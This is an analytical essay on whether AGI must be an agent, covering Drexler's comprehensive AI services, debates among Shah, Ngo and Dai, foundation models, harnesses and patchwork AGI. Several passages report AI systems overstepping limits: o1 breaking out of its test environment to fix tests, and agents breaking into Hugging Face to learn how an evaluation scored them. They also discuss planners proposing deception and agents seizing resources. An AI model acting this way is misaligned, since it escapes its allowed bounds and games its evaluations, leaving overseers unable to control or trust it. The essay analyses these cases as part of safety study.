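Dai proposed a similar fix in the 2019 discussion, saying that an AGI's internal thinking would resemble that of a utility maximizer. He then noticed that this definition would also cover systems whose preferences concern only abstract worlds or the next few minutes, and systems without general intelligence. He revised it to describe a system that tries to steer the future according to a preference ordering, using a wide range of skills. Shah objected that a preference ordering is a useless model of a calculator and a poor model of most trained programs, which repeat behavior that worked in training and can't easily revise it when circumstances change. Shah's description fits the game-playing systems of 2019 better than it fits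 a coding agent that changes its approach after a failed test.

Another fix is to let the utility function refer only to results, such as how much food a bacterium finds. The claim that something maximizes utility can then be false. For example, a bacterium that swims in circles beside a food source is not maximizing the food it finds. But someone has to specify the relevant result first, and reasonable people may specify different ones.

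Shah had also suggested testing whether a system has a certain goal by working out how best to achieve that goal and checking whether this predicts what the system does in new circumstances. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* uses a related standard, under which a system wants something "in the behaviorist sense" if it keeps returning to a target whatever gets in its way. No one would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people would start to talk about its goals, whatever was going on inside it, if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

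Another proposal from these forum debates is to test a system that produces only text by asking whether it would use a strange way to manipulate its readers that its designers never foresaw. An agent would by default, because it predicts the consequences of its output and chooses the output partly for those consequences, while a system that only answers the question would not. In translation, the test separates a program that imitates human translators from one that searches for wording that will earn five-star ratings. The second program might find that flattering a customer works better than translating accurately.

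The test identifies the right feature, the use of predicted consequences to choose an output, but behavior is imperfect evidence of it. An agent with a strong commitment to honesty would not use the trick, yet it would still have goals. A language model might manipulate a reader because it learned from manipulative text, without predicting the effect. Testers could get better evidence by changing which tactics earn high ratings. If the system switches to a tactic that now earns higher ratings, without further training, imitation becomes a much less likely explanation.

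None of these fixes produces a sharp boundary, but they do add measurable properties to a definition, such as how many kinds of obstacle a system can get around and how far from its training conditions it still aims for the same result.

### From general ability to goals

Even if a definition of AGI doesn't mention agency, an AGI might need it. The argument has three premises:

1. An AGI can perform every cognitive task that a human can.
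2. Some of those tasks require planning over months or years.
3. Only a goal-directed system can perform such tasks.

If all three are true, every AGI is goal-directed over long periods.

The first premise holds for definitions that require a system to do all human tasks, but not for those that require most. If each task counts once, most cognitive tasks take less than a day, so a system that cannot pursue long projects could still meet a definition that requires most tasks.

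The second premise is hard to deny. In the discussion with Shah, Ngo gave the example of a chief executive, who has to respond to worldwide trends and to surprises such as a hurricane hitting a factory.

The third premise is the most controversial because a system can make a plan without pursuing it. A navigation app, for example, finds the best route but doesn't drive the car. *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), also by Shah, suggests dividing long tasks between systems that each work for an hour. One system would produce a plan, and another would carry out the next step and leave instructions for the system after it. Each could be goal-directed within its hour, but none would optimize anything beyond it.

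Ngo doubts that complex work can be divided so easily among separate services. While writing *Comments on CAIS*, he had to constantly revise his overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he couldn't see how to split that work between several services. A system that coordinates the services would also need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow a plan from start to finish. Shah agreed that the dispute depends on how far tasks can be divided.

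Long plans also go wrong. If a project has 100 steps and each has a 99% chance of working, the chance that all of them work is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Something has to notice the failures and find another way to the same result, as in the blender example. A human supervisor could do this, but then the system hasn't performed the whole task. A set of hourly systems could also do it if each one read the notes and corrected the plan. The set as a whole would then be goal-directed, even though none of its parts planned more than an hour ahead.

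The third premise is therefore plausible for a complete system that has to finish long projects without help, but such a system need not have an unbounded goal. An architect can spend three years on a library, overcome dozens of setbacks and stop when it opens. Expected-utility maximization doesn't imply an unbounded goal either, because a service could maximize utility up to a deadline, as Shah pointed out. Ngo asked what such a service would do if it found it could seize far more resources before the deadline. Shah conceded that it would seize them, but hoped that a short enough time limit would leave it no way to use them.

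### Competition between tools and agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues only that people will turn general systems into agents because agents work better. It opposes a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that AGI should by default work like Google Maps. On Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. The tool then explains the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action.

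Gwern argues on economic grounds that the person becomes a bottleneck. If a human overseer takes up half the time a trading system needs for each decision, better software can at most double the system's speed. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and later picked among the program's suggestions. By around 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human errors, some as simple as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern adds that customers want to be at their destination rather than to be given good directions.

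This argument is strong where speed matters and mistakes do little harm. It is weaker for a decision a company makes once a year, when an hour of human review adds a negligible delay. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but expects the pressure toward agents to persist.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do whatever a tool does by restricting itself to giving answers, so it should never do worse, and it does better whenever acting helps. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. Gwern's examples include programs that run experiments to get the most useful data, and neural networks that choose which part of an image to examine. Running an experiment changes something in the world, but choosing where to look in an image is an internal choice, and a system can make millions of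 those without pursuing goals in the world. The examples show that choosing what to compute is valuable, which is a weaker conclusion than that intelligence needs goals in the world.

*AI safety without goal-directed behavior* agrees with part of this. Shah expected superintelligent systems to be goal-directed by default because of economic efficiency. But efficiency is a reason for people to build agents, and people can respond to other reasons too. If goal-directedness results from people's choices rather than mathematical necessity, choosing the right goals isn't the only remedy. People could also look for equally useful alternatives, such as a system that takes instructions in ordinary language and has enough common sense not to resist a change of plan. Shah didn't claim to know how to build one. A critic in the comments warned that such designs would have to be both efficient and safe,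 and that competition might push them back toward ordinary agents. Shah later wrote that reinforcement learning had become a more plausible route to AGI than he had thought, which made goal-directed systems more likely.

### Agent products in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, Aguirre reported that autonomy still lagged behind the other abilities of AI systems, and that companies were calling 2025 the "year of the agent". By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both publishing definitions of agents for their users. Chatbots could discuss hundreds of subjects before companies spent heavily on making them work alone for longer, which counts against the idea that general ability automatically produces autonomy. This sequence fits Gwern's economic prediction much better. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the 2025 AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says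 that companies build agents because customers want them.

The same page argues that developers can't simply choose to build a docile tool, because training a system to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. It cites OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This counts as goal-directed by the blender standard because the model found an unplanned way around an obstacle. It was still pursuing a result that people had assigned.

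A larger incident followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them. The break-in is evidence for Ngo's worry about deadlines, because agents with a bounded task went far outside it to get something that would help them with it. It is poor evidence that the agents had an unbounded aim, because learning how they were scored is a limited one.

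## Comprehensive AI services

Much of the argument over whether AGI has to be an agent began as a response to *Reframing Superintelligence*. In that report, Drexler describes how AI could become generally intelligent without anyone building an "AGI agent", his term for a single, general, goal-directed system that acts in the world. His alternative, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), models general intelligence as a set of services that can together perform any task and develop new services.

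Drexler was already known for his work on nanotechnology, and Ngo noticed a parallel between that work and the report. Ngo's review of the report also appeared as *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). In nanotechnology, Drexler had promoted manufacturing with atomic precision rather than tiny machines that copy themselves. In both fields, a production process has the power to make new things, and the products don't need it.

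### What counts as a service

Drexler defines services as "tasks performed to serve a client". The client can be a person or another program. In a self-driving car, for example, the vision software serves the software that plans the route. Drexler adds that services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Shah's summary of the report defines an AI service as an AI system that performs a task within these bounds. This stricter definition is more useful because it excludes a program that tries to make its owner as much money as possible, forever.

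A bounded service can still use broad knowledge. A translation system, for example, could draw on psychology, history, geophysics and engineering but only translate text. A bounded service can also be an agent. A program that drives a car to an address is goal-directed, but its task ends when the car arrives.

A service also has to perform a specific task that people can identify. Ngo points out that if any useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be a service and a person would be a system of services.

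### One new task, from request to release

Suppose a maritime archive has 40,000 pages of eighteenth-century ships' logs and wants the daily wind and position from each page in a spreadsheet. No existing service does this. In Drexler's model, the job would go through roughly these steps:

1. A conversational service discusses the request with the archivists. It asks what to do about illegible entries, and suggests marking guesses as guesses because a model of human approval predicts that the archivists will want this.
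2. A matching service looks for existing services that are close to the task. The closest one reads handwritten parish registers.
3. A development service, which is a service whose task is to build other services, takes over. It collects 2,000 log pages that volunteers have already transcribed, sets 200 aside for testing, and trains a copy of the parish-register reader on the rest.
4. A separate testing service looks for failures. It finds that the new reader confuses "S.E." with "S.W." on stained pages, so the development service adds more stained pages to the training data and tries again.
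5. When the reader passes its tests, the development service releases it in a fixed form. The reader takes in a page, returns a few rows of data and stops.
6. Archivists correct the mistakes they notice. A monitoring service collects the corrections, and the development service uses them to train the next version.

For the matching in step 2, Drexler suggests embeddings, which represent things as lists of numbers so that similar things have similar lists. Cosine similarity is a common measure of how close two lists are. If the squares of each list's entries add up to 1, it is the sum of the products of the lists' corresponding entries. Suppose the three entries stand for handwriting, nautical language and speech, and the archive's task is (0.8, 0.6, 0). The task's similarity is 0.8 to the parish-register reader, at (1, 0, 0); 0.6 to a translator of shipping contracts, at (0, 1, 0); and 0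 to a service that transcribes phone calls, at (0, 0, 1).

Real embeddings have tens to thousands of entries, most of which have no meaning that anyone could name. Searching them is fast even at large scale. Drexler cites a method that finds 100 near neighbors among more than ten million embeddings in milliseconds on a single processor. Alibaba used this method to recommend products.

Drexler pictures the existing services as tiles that cover a space of possible tasks. The archive's job falls into a gap between tiles. A second layer of services can adapt an existing system to fill a gap, and a third layer of research services can look for new designs and training methods. Each layer covers more tasks than the one before it but takes longer and costs more the first time someone uses it.

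### Learning, performing and long-term goals

All the learning in the archive's project happens during development. The released reader doesn't learn, so if it misreads an unfamiliar abbreviation one day, it will misread it again the next. But the archive knows that the reader it is using is the one it tested. The next version can also learn from every customer. If 50 archives each correct 20 pages a week, the development service receives 1,000 corrected pages a week. Drexler makes the same point about self-driving cars: N cars gather experience N times as fast as one car, and each bears only 1/N of the cost of training.

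The separation is less clear when a system has fixed weights but can take notes. Shah returned to the subject two years later and warned that people might not notice such a system learning. It could read genetics textbooks as one step in a plan and then act on what it had read, without anyone retraining it.

Neither the reader nor the development service needs a long-term goal, because the reader's job ends when it finishes the page and the development service's job ends when a version passes its tests. Drexler argues that making these systems better at their jobs would narrow their behavior further, since optimization tends to remove computing spent on anything else. In his view, the parts of a well-optimized system would have no spare computing for unrelated aims such as world domination.

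This argument assumes that activity outside the task doesn't help with the task. When it does help, optimization can favor it, and the agents in the Hugging Face break-in apparently left their bounded task for that reason. A time limit and a budget therefore don't keep a service within its task unless something also prevents outside activity from helping with the task.

### General intelligence as the development of new abilities

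Drexler thinks general intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. Humans develop them by learning, while a computer system can also build another system that has the missing capability. A set of services that can always build the next service someone needs is therefore generally intelligent, even if each service is fairly narrow.

Drexler lists four abilities that would show that a coordinated pool of AI resources had reached general, high-level AI, even if no single part of the pool had all four. The pool could do theoretical physics and biomedical research, hold conversations about any AI task, design and implement things as different as spacecraft and self-driving cars, and automate the development of the next generation of AI systems for designing AI.

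The fourth ability allows the pool to improve itself as a whole. Drexler argues that the remaining work in AI research consists of human tasks, so if AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can gradually automate all of AI research. Better development services would then help to build even better ones. Drexler calls this recursive technology improvement, to distinguish it from an agent that rewrites its own code. It resembles a research community, where one group's training method ends up in another group's system.

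Drexler also equates "comprehensive" in CAIS with "general" in AGI. This makes part of his claim true by definition, because a task that an AGI agent could do and the services couldn't would only show that the services weren't comprehensive yet. Whether anyone can build a comprehensive set is an empirical question. Drexler uses the phrase "asymptotically comprehensive", meaning that coverage keeps getting closer to complete but may never reach it.

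### The case against building AGI agents

Drexler argues that AGI agents offer "no compelling value". People value AI for what it does, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient, and no such job requires every possible skill. The demand for new services does require generality, because nobody knows what people will want next. Development services meet that demand. An AGI agent would need the equivalent of those development services, along with everything else, inside one system that is hard to inspect.

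Drexler also argues that a system able to improve itself into an AGI agent would first have to be good at AI development. Its owners could use it for ordinary development work as soon as it reached that point, and they would gain little by building it into an autonomous agent. Keeping the parts separate would also let developers test each one, compare rival proposals and use one system to check another's work for faults.

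If Drexler is right about what services can do, an AGI agent has no unique function, but it could still be cheaper, faster or better than services. In an essay on tools and agents, Gwern argues that agents do have such an advantage, partly because an agent can improve its own thinking. Shah replied that services would get that benefit too, because in the services model other services would improve them. He still expected agents to gain from removing the boundaries between services.

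Dai objected that if the first AGI agent could let its owner take over the world, some people would find that a compelling enough reason to build one. Shah guessed that Drexler would answer that the agent wouldn't be much more capable than the services everyone else already had. Dai wasn't satisfied, because Drexler discusses at length how the world could use advanced services to prepare defenses against AGI agents, which suggests that he considers such agents a special threat.

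Drexler thinks that curiosity and long-standing ambition will probably lead someone to build AGI agents unless others actively prevent it, and that advanced services would make building them easier. He also accepts that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

### Whether CAIS is AGI

A complete version of CAIS is AGI if AGI is defined by task coverage, as something that can do all the tasks humans can do. Shah made this point to Ngo in 2019. Another participant in that discussion later recalled Drexler saying in conversation that CAIS is a form of AGI, but not an agent-like one. This account is secondhand, but it agrees with the report, where Drexler writes that broad, integrated services that can be extended to new tasks constitute "general artificial intelligence".

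CAIS is not AGI under a definition that requires a single goal-directed agent, because the system as a whole has no single goal. It may contain rival services that criticize one another's work, and their clients may want incompatible things. Drexler points out that even if every service behaved like a rational agent with its own utility function, the whole set wouldn't have to behave like one. Two companies bidding for the same contract can each act consistently without pursuing the same outcome.

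CAIS could partly meet definitions of AGI that require autonomy. Drexler distinguishes three roles for people in AI development: participating in the work, guiding it by setting objectives and judging results, and monitoring it for danger. Only participation necessarily slows the work. If people guided and monitored CAIS but did none of the work, it would be highly autonomous in the sense that it could work without help, although it would still take its aims from clients.

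Task coverage also depends on how long the system may take. Suppose testers give a set of services 100 new tasks. Existing services can do 80 of them immediately and another 15 after up to a day of adaptation. Research services solve 4 more within a month, and the system fails at the remaining one.

| Time allowed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| One day | 95% |
| One month | 99% |

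With a threshold of 90%, this system would count as AGI if it were allowed a day, but not if it had to respond immediately. People also need time to learn new jobs, so some delay is fair. But a person can usually make coffee with an unfamiliar machine within a few minutes, and a system that had to commission a new service for each such machine would not match human generality well.

Shah didn't mind which term people used, as long as they noted which properties a system has. That is sensible for predicting what a system will do. But if someone has to decide, yes or no, whether a system is an AGI, the definition has to say whether agency is required.

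### Pressure to merge services into an agent

Ngo expected AI services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI, but he doubted that AI would remain a collection of services. Humans, the only general intelligences we know of, are individuals with open-ended goals, and he thought this was some reason to expect AGI to be similar. The reason is stronger if AI progress comes mostly from a vast, partly random search like human evolution.

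Drexler draws the opposite lesson from evolution. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* describes a deep rejection of anthropomorphism as central to his thinking. His retrospective essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* explains that animals needed a drive to preserve themselves because those without one left no descendants. Developers select AI models for how well they perform tasks, and a model's survival isn't part of the training objective. This is a good reason not to assume that AI systems will have a survival instinct, but a weaker reason to expect them to remain separate services, because tasks can also reward persistence and broad planning.

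Ngo's more practical argument is that combining services would be more efficient. People use the same faculties for most of what they do. If many services also need similar faculties, it would be more efficient to combine them in one system, especially one that learns new tasks quickly and doesn't need retraining for each. Companies would also become more efficient by removing people from the process. Once a chief executive can't improve on the strategy one AI proposes or on how another AI carries it out, the company has little reason to keep the chief executive. The combined system would then make decisions and act on them, possibly with an unbounded goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it a more relevant threat than the others under discussion.

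Drexler's partial answer is that the need for speed on a battlefield or a trading floor gives people a strong incentive to let AI make tactical decisions, but strategic decisions are slower and have higher stakes, so people have time to weigh the AI's advice and good reason to keep control. This works only while people can tell good advice from bad, and in Ngo's scenario they no longer can, so their review becomes a formality.

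Dai thought someone could easily turn services into an AGI deliberately. Shah answered with his idea of dividing a long task between one service that plans for an hour and another that carries out the next step. He expected such a pair to be generally intelligent without adopting dangerous subgoals, such as deceiving people who might interfere.

Dai then asked what would happen if someone requested a plan to cure cancer. A time limit on the planner would not prevent it from producing a plan that involves deceiving people or even causing human extinction. Shah conceded the point. The dangerous subgoals would be in the plan and not in the planner, which he thought was easier to deal with, though he couldn't fully explain why. One advantage is that people can read a plan before anyone carries it out, but Dai worried that someone in a hurry would remove that step.

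Dai later asked why someone couldn't connect a planning service to one that carries out the plans, and give the pair access to other services over the internet. Shah replied that Drexler wouldn't call the result an AGI agent, because nobody had trained the whole system to pursue one long-term goal. What it pursued would depend on what people asked for.

This exchange weakens the contrast between services and agents in practice. Dai's combination wouldn't count as an agent under a definition that requires a goal inside a trained model, but it would under one based on what the whole system does to the world, for as long as it was carrying out the plan.

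### Whether one system works better

Shah's more direct reason for expecting unified systems to win was the success of end-to-end training, in which one system learns to go from the raw input to the final result without human-designed stages in between. This had beaten more structured approaches in computer vision and language processing, and in 2019 it seemed to be doing the same in robotics. Shah agreed with Drexler that services would come first, because structured systems need less computing power, but he expected a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one.

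In emails that Shah published with his permission, Drexler replied that this evidence came from narrow tasks. A system that does many different things has many different inputs and results, so there is no single "end to end" to train. He expected few direct links between skills such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek, so he saw little to gain by merging them. Keeping skills separate also makes them easier to reuse elsewhere.

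One reader proposed testing this by connecting the internal layers of a network that plays Mario to those of a network that translates Greek, training them, and seeing whether either makes much use of the other's computations. Another reader pointed out that services can be partly merged. For example, a translation service, a keyboard's autocorrect and a text classifier could all rely on one language model and send their errors back to improve it. Shah broadly agreed, but warned that the shared part would become harder for people to understand as it adapted to all its users.

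He later restated his view as a moving boundary. Each task has a threshold of data, computing power and model size above which a unified system performs better, and harder tasks have higher thresholds. As resources grow, unified systems take over tasks that structured systems used to do, while people use new structured systems to attempt even harder ones. On this view, Drexler is right about the hardest tasks at any given time, but unified systems eventually do better on each of them. This restated view fits the later history better than either of their original positions.

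### Services that need a general reasoner

Dai also argued that some services can't be narrow. For example, a government may want to know how disruptive a new technology will be. There are few past examples to train on, and the new technology may change society in ways that none of them did, so a narrow system could easily miss what matters most. A general reasoner might do better, but anyone who had one could use it in place of many of the narrow services, and by then CAIS would no longer describe the world.

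Shah had no detailed account of how such a service would work. He relied on the broader pattern that people keep finding ways to automate more complex tasks, and he expected these to remain specific tasks. This is weak support, since a general reasoner would also be a way to automate more complex tasks.

Dai's argument succeeds against the idea of a world made up only of narrow systems. It is weaker against the definition of a service, which limits the task a system performs but not the knowledge it uses. A general reasoner that writes one report on one technology and then stops is providing a service. A general reasoner would not make every other service redundant, because using it to add up a column of figures would be wasteful, and a specialized model may still predict protein structures better. It would replace services that differ only in subject, such as answering questions about law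 and answering questions about medicine.

### Foundation models

The report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on its language model GPT-2. More than four years later, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett argued in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* that Drexler had missed the importance of foundation models. These are large models that developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks with little extra work.

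Barnett compares two imaginary economies. In one, automating each task costs $1 trillion. In the other, a foundation model costs $999 billion and each task after that costs $1 billion.

| Tasks automated | Separate systems | Shared foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

Automating the first task costs the same in both economies. In the first economy, automation then spreads slowly, starting with the most profitable tasks. In the second, almost no automation happens until the foundation model exists, and then almost every task becomes affordable to automate at once. Barnett noted that real progress is less abrupt, because each generation of models has been somewhat more general than the last. He also expected a few companies to dominate, since only they could afford the initial training.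 He warned that a flaw in one foundation model could spread to every service built on it.

Barnett criticizes a picture in which developers train a new model from scratch for every task, but acknowledges that Drexler may not have intended this. It is not quite what Drexler describes, since he includes adapting a trained network to a similar task, as in the archive example. His mistake was to underestimate how much a single system could cover. He expected diminishing returns from trying to make one system span the whole range of human knowledge, and found it difficult to imagine what that would mean.

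Drexler reviewed his report in 2023 and said that language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. He had pictured specialized systems providing specialized services, but a single technology could now translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that an AGI agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had believed, and that people would probably develop them. He wrote that language models had no goals of their own but could readily play the role of a system that did.

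He kept the rest of the model, in which developers adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and prompts, making them cheaper and more reliable. He summed this up as "Generality facilitates specialization." Barnett similarly expects specialized models to remain in use because general models cost more to run. A company that needs only translation will want something smaller, but a model for a chief executive's job might need to be as general as possible.

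When a general model does a bounded job, something outside the model usually has to set the limits. One commenter on Barnett's post described doing this with a second network, which learns to compress and reconstruct the main model's training inputs. If it reconstructs a new input badly, the input is probably unlike the training data, and the surrounding program hands control to a simpler system. The commenter said that self-driving cars have a similar series of fallbacks, ending with a basic controller that applies the brakes. In this arrangement, the service is the model together with the software around it, since the model alone could do many other things.

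### The model in 2025 and 2026

Drexler now presents his work as a framework for thinking about options, not a prediction. But the 2019 report did make predictions, and the AI industry has since tested some of them.

Drexler was wrong about what the services would be made of. The leading AI products of 2026 are general-purpose models, and one model can handle requests that he expected to be split among many separate systems. This favors Shah's view of unified training and Barnett's point about shared costs. It also weakens one of the safety advantages Drexler claimed. He wanted developers to limit what each component knows, so that people could work out what it might be able to do. Limiting knowledge is difficult when the planner, the critic and the worker are all copies of a model trained on much of the internet.

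His predictions about how people would use AI were more accurate. Customers mostly give these models tasks with a clear end, such as translating a document or fixing a bug. Developers still train a model, release it with fixed weights and then replace it with a new version. Some companies also sell routers, which split up a request and send each part to the most suitable model, like the matching service in the archive example.

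Groups of models have become common too. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (June 2025), Drexler points to products in which one model directs several specialized agents, and argues that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". The textbook chapter *AGI Systems* goes further and treats AGI as mainly a problem of integrating different components, including memory and continuous learning. The model that directs the others resembles the overseer that worried Ngo, because it needs a broad understanding of the job and decides what the others do. Whether it counts as a bounded service depends on whether its assignment has a natural end, like coordinating the repair of one program, or is open-ended, like running a company.

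*Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes how Drexler would organize larger projects. Several AI systems propose competing plans and criticize each other's proposals. People choose among the plans with advice from other systems. Specialized systems, each with its own budget and limited authority, carry out parts of the chosen plan, and others check the results so that people can revise it. Drexler compares this to how institutions send spacecraft to the Moon even though no single person understands the whole project. He concludes that even superintelligent systems could fill these roles without open-ended goals of their own.

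The comparison shows that a group can achieve something far beyond any of its members. It is weaker evidence that AI services can be controlled, because institutions drift from their purposes and their members, unlike AI systems, can't copy themselves. Drexler relies on differences between the systems to prevent them from colluding, so his design needs more variety than a team of identical models provides.

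Barnett credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs rather than one huge system. A critic replied that there were millions only in the trivial sense that GPT-4 had many copies, and only a handful in the sense that mattered. Each count is right for a different purpose. If one copy of a model translates a contract and another repairs a website, they provide two services, with different clients and stopping points, but they share any flaw in the model.

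## What counts as one system

Whether two copies of a model are one AI or two also affects whether anyone has built AGI. Suppose a definition requires human-level performance on at least 90 of 100 tasks, and testers get these hypothetical results on a single day:

| Unit of assessment | What it includes | Tasks at human level |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | A trained network that reads and writes text | 50 |
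| Model with harness | The model plus notes, search and a way to run code | 70 |
| Team of agents | Several of these, with one directing the rest | 80 |
| One company's systems | The team plus separate speech, image and robot software | 92 |
| Market | Every AI service that anyone sells | 99 |

AGI exists if the unit is the company or the market, but not if it is the team or anything smaller. The verdict can therefore change even if the software stays the same. The last two rows also use a generous count, which credits a task if any one part can do it. Adding parts can never lower this count, and the count doesn't test whether the parts can work together.

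### The model and its harness

Changing the harness can change a model's score substantially. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an AI can reproduce the results of research papers. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33.33% and 42.22% in two harnesses, according to the page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* on Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The model scored 77.78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness, according to the leaderboard's page *Claude Code*. The organizers declared the benchmark solved after correcting a few grading errors by hand, as *CORE-Bench Hard* explains.

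A popular harness can also hinder a model. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a task that allowed only a limited number of queries to a function. In several runs, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used most of its queries on a script that didn't print the results, so the model learned nothing from them. With every harness, METR gave the model a budget of 8 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), and it considered whether Claude Code needed more. A full description of the unit therefore includes its computing budget.

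Burnell and colleagues argue for judging the whole system, because its parts are hard to separate and a score for the model alone wouldn't represent how the system performs in use. They add that human brains also have modules with different functions, yet nobody would assess a person's intelligence by testing only their visual cortex.

They admit that if tools count as part of the system, a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer tests its memory. Burnell and colleagues would at least give the human participants the same tools. This deals with much of the calculator problem, because both sides then have the advantage, but the history quiz would still compare how well people and machines search.

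Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of tools. They use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a system relies on its strengths to make up for serious weaknesses, which can create a "brittle illusion of general capability". One example is loading an entire codebase into a model's context window because the model can't store what it learned about the code the day before. This uses a lot of computing power, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that require weeks of accumulated context. Search tools can also hide a model's inability to reliably retrieve facts from its training and its lack of a lasting record of its own experiences.

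The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Hendrycks and colleagues object to substitutes that fail where the real ability would succeed, not to extra parts as such. They suggest that long-term memory could take the form of an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it works. They also tested GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, in which OpenAI's software chooses between a fast model and a slower one that reasons for longer, so even that score isn't for a single model.

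A test that lasts for months can reveal such failures even with every tool switched on. If a system's notes and search tools work as well as an employee's memory, there is little reason to exclude them from the system. Switching the tools off is still the best way to find out which part is weak.

The harness also has to exist before the testers choose the tasks. If an engineer sees the tasks and then writes a strategy for them into the harness, some of the score reflects the engineer's work. Readers can't reliably tell from a harness's label whether this has happened. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues note that many harnesses built for one benchmark are quite general in design.

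### Teams of agents and a company's combined record

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid motion that had been open for about 90 years. The proof shows that the speed of a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force can grow without limit in a finite time. The announcement came within days of claims that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. The AGI Society warned against combining the two, because abilities that a company demonstrates across several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra.

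According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the proof came from an internal model "significantly more capable" than Astra. Astra then spent 17 hours writing the proof in the Lean language and verifying it. That is an impressive skill, but it is different from discovering the proof. The company's combined record shows what its technology can do, but not that any one system available to customers has all of those abilities.

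The internal model isn't obviously the right thing to count as one system either. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. OpenAI gave different versions of the problem to different groups, and later used its coding agent Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. After the agents solved a related problem, staff moved more of them to Navier–Stokes. Partway through, staff also replaced the model with a version that had been trained further. Quanta Magazine describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

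The group of 10,000 could be the unit, but it depended on ideas that Codex had gathered from other groups. The smallest unit that did all the work from problem to proof therefore included several groups, Codex and some human guidance. Their success doesn't show that one agent could have done the same alone.

Treating a group this large as one system also changes the comparison with humans. The agents took about 88 hours. If 10,000 of them ran the whole time, they worked about 880,000 hours in total, or about 440 years for a person who works 2,000 hours a year. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AGI with a single person and distinguish it from "economy-level AI". A definition that accepts large teams of agents needs a different comparison, such as a research community with a similar budget.

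### AGI as a patchwork

A market of AI services is the largest unit in the table. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define AGI as a general-purpose system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. They propose that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of AGI but have complementary skills. They cite Drexler's CAIS as a precedent.

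Their example is a financial report produced by four agents. Agent A takes the request and directs the others. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income, and Agent D runs code to analyze the trends. Agent A then writes the summary. None of the four could produce the report alone. The specialists could share one underlying model and still differ in ability, because a harness that suits one kind of work often makes an agent worse at others.

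A patchwork doesn't need an Agent A, because agents could find each other through directories and ask for help or buy it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore describe AGI as possibly a "state of affairs" rather than an entity. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) restates the idea that the general capability belongs to the network rather than to any agent in it. The network could also cross the threshold for AGI suddenly if someone introduced a program that was much better at dividing up tasks, even if none of the existing agents had improved.

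Tomašev and colleagues would recognize a patchwork AGI by checking whether a network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, and whether it does so across enough cognitive domains to count as general. The four agents in the financial report example already meet the first requirement, so only breadth separates AGI from ordinary cooperation. The human economy easily meets both requirements, yet few people would call it a single intelligent being. A market can therefore have general capability without containing anything that should be called "an AGI". The market may still be the right thing to measure for someone who wants to know whether AI can do all human work.

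The patchwork may also include people. Tomašev and colleagues accept that including them risks making the idea trivial, but they would still count a network as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if the AI agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow or physical jobs. For task coverage, a stricter rule makes more sense, because the network's AI hasn't done the jobs that people were hired to do. If 15 of the market's 99 tasks in the opening table depended on hired people, AI would cover only 84, and the market would miss the threshold of 90.

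### Criteria for one system

Four features might make several programs one system: a common interface, shared memory, central coordination and common ownership.

A common interface doesn't make separate programs one system, just as a telephone operator who can connect callers to every business in town doesn't turn those businesses into one. The forecasting site Metaculus tried to exclude this kind of arrangement in a question that the prediction market Manifold copied. Manifold's version, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a "single unified software system" and rules out a set of specialized programs cobbled together. The system must be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on a quiz or report its progress while it assembles a model car. Separate programs behind a common interface would fail if the program that talks had no information about the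 program that moves the robot arm. Giving both programs access to the same log could solve this, so the requirement is mostly about shared information.

Shared memory is a better criterion. By that test, two copies of a model that work for different customers count as separate systems, because neither can use what the other has learned on the job. Within one system, information only has to reach the part that needs it, since even colleagues in a small office don't know everything about each other's work.

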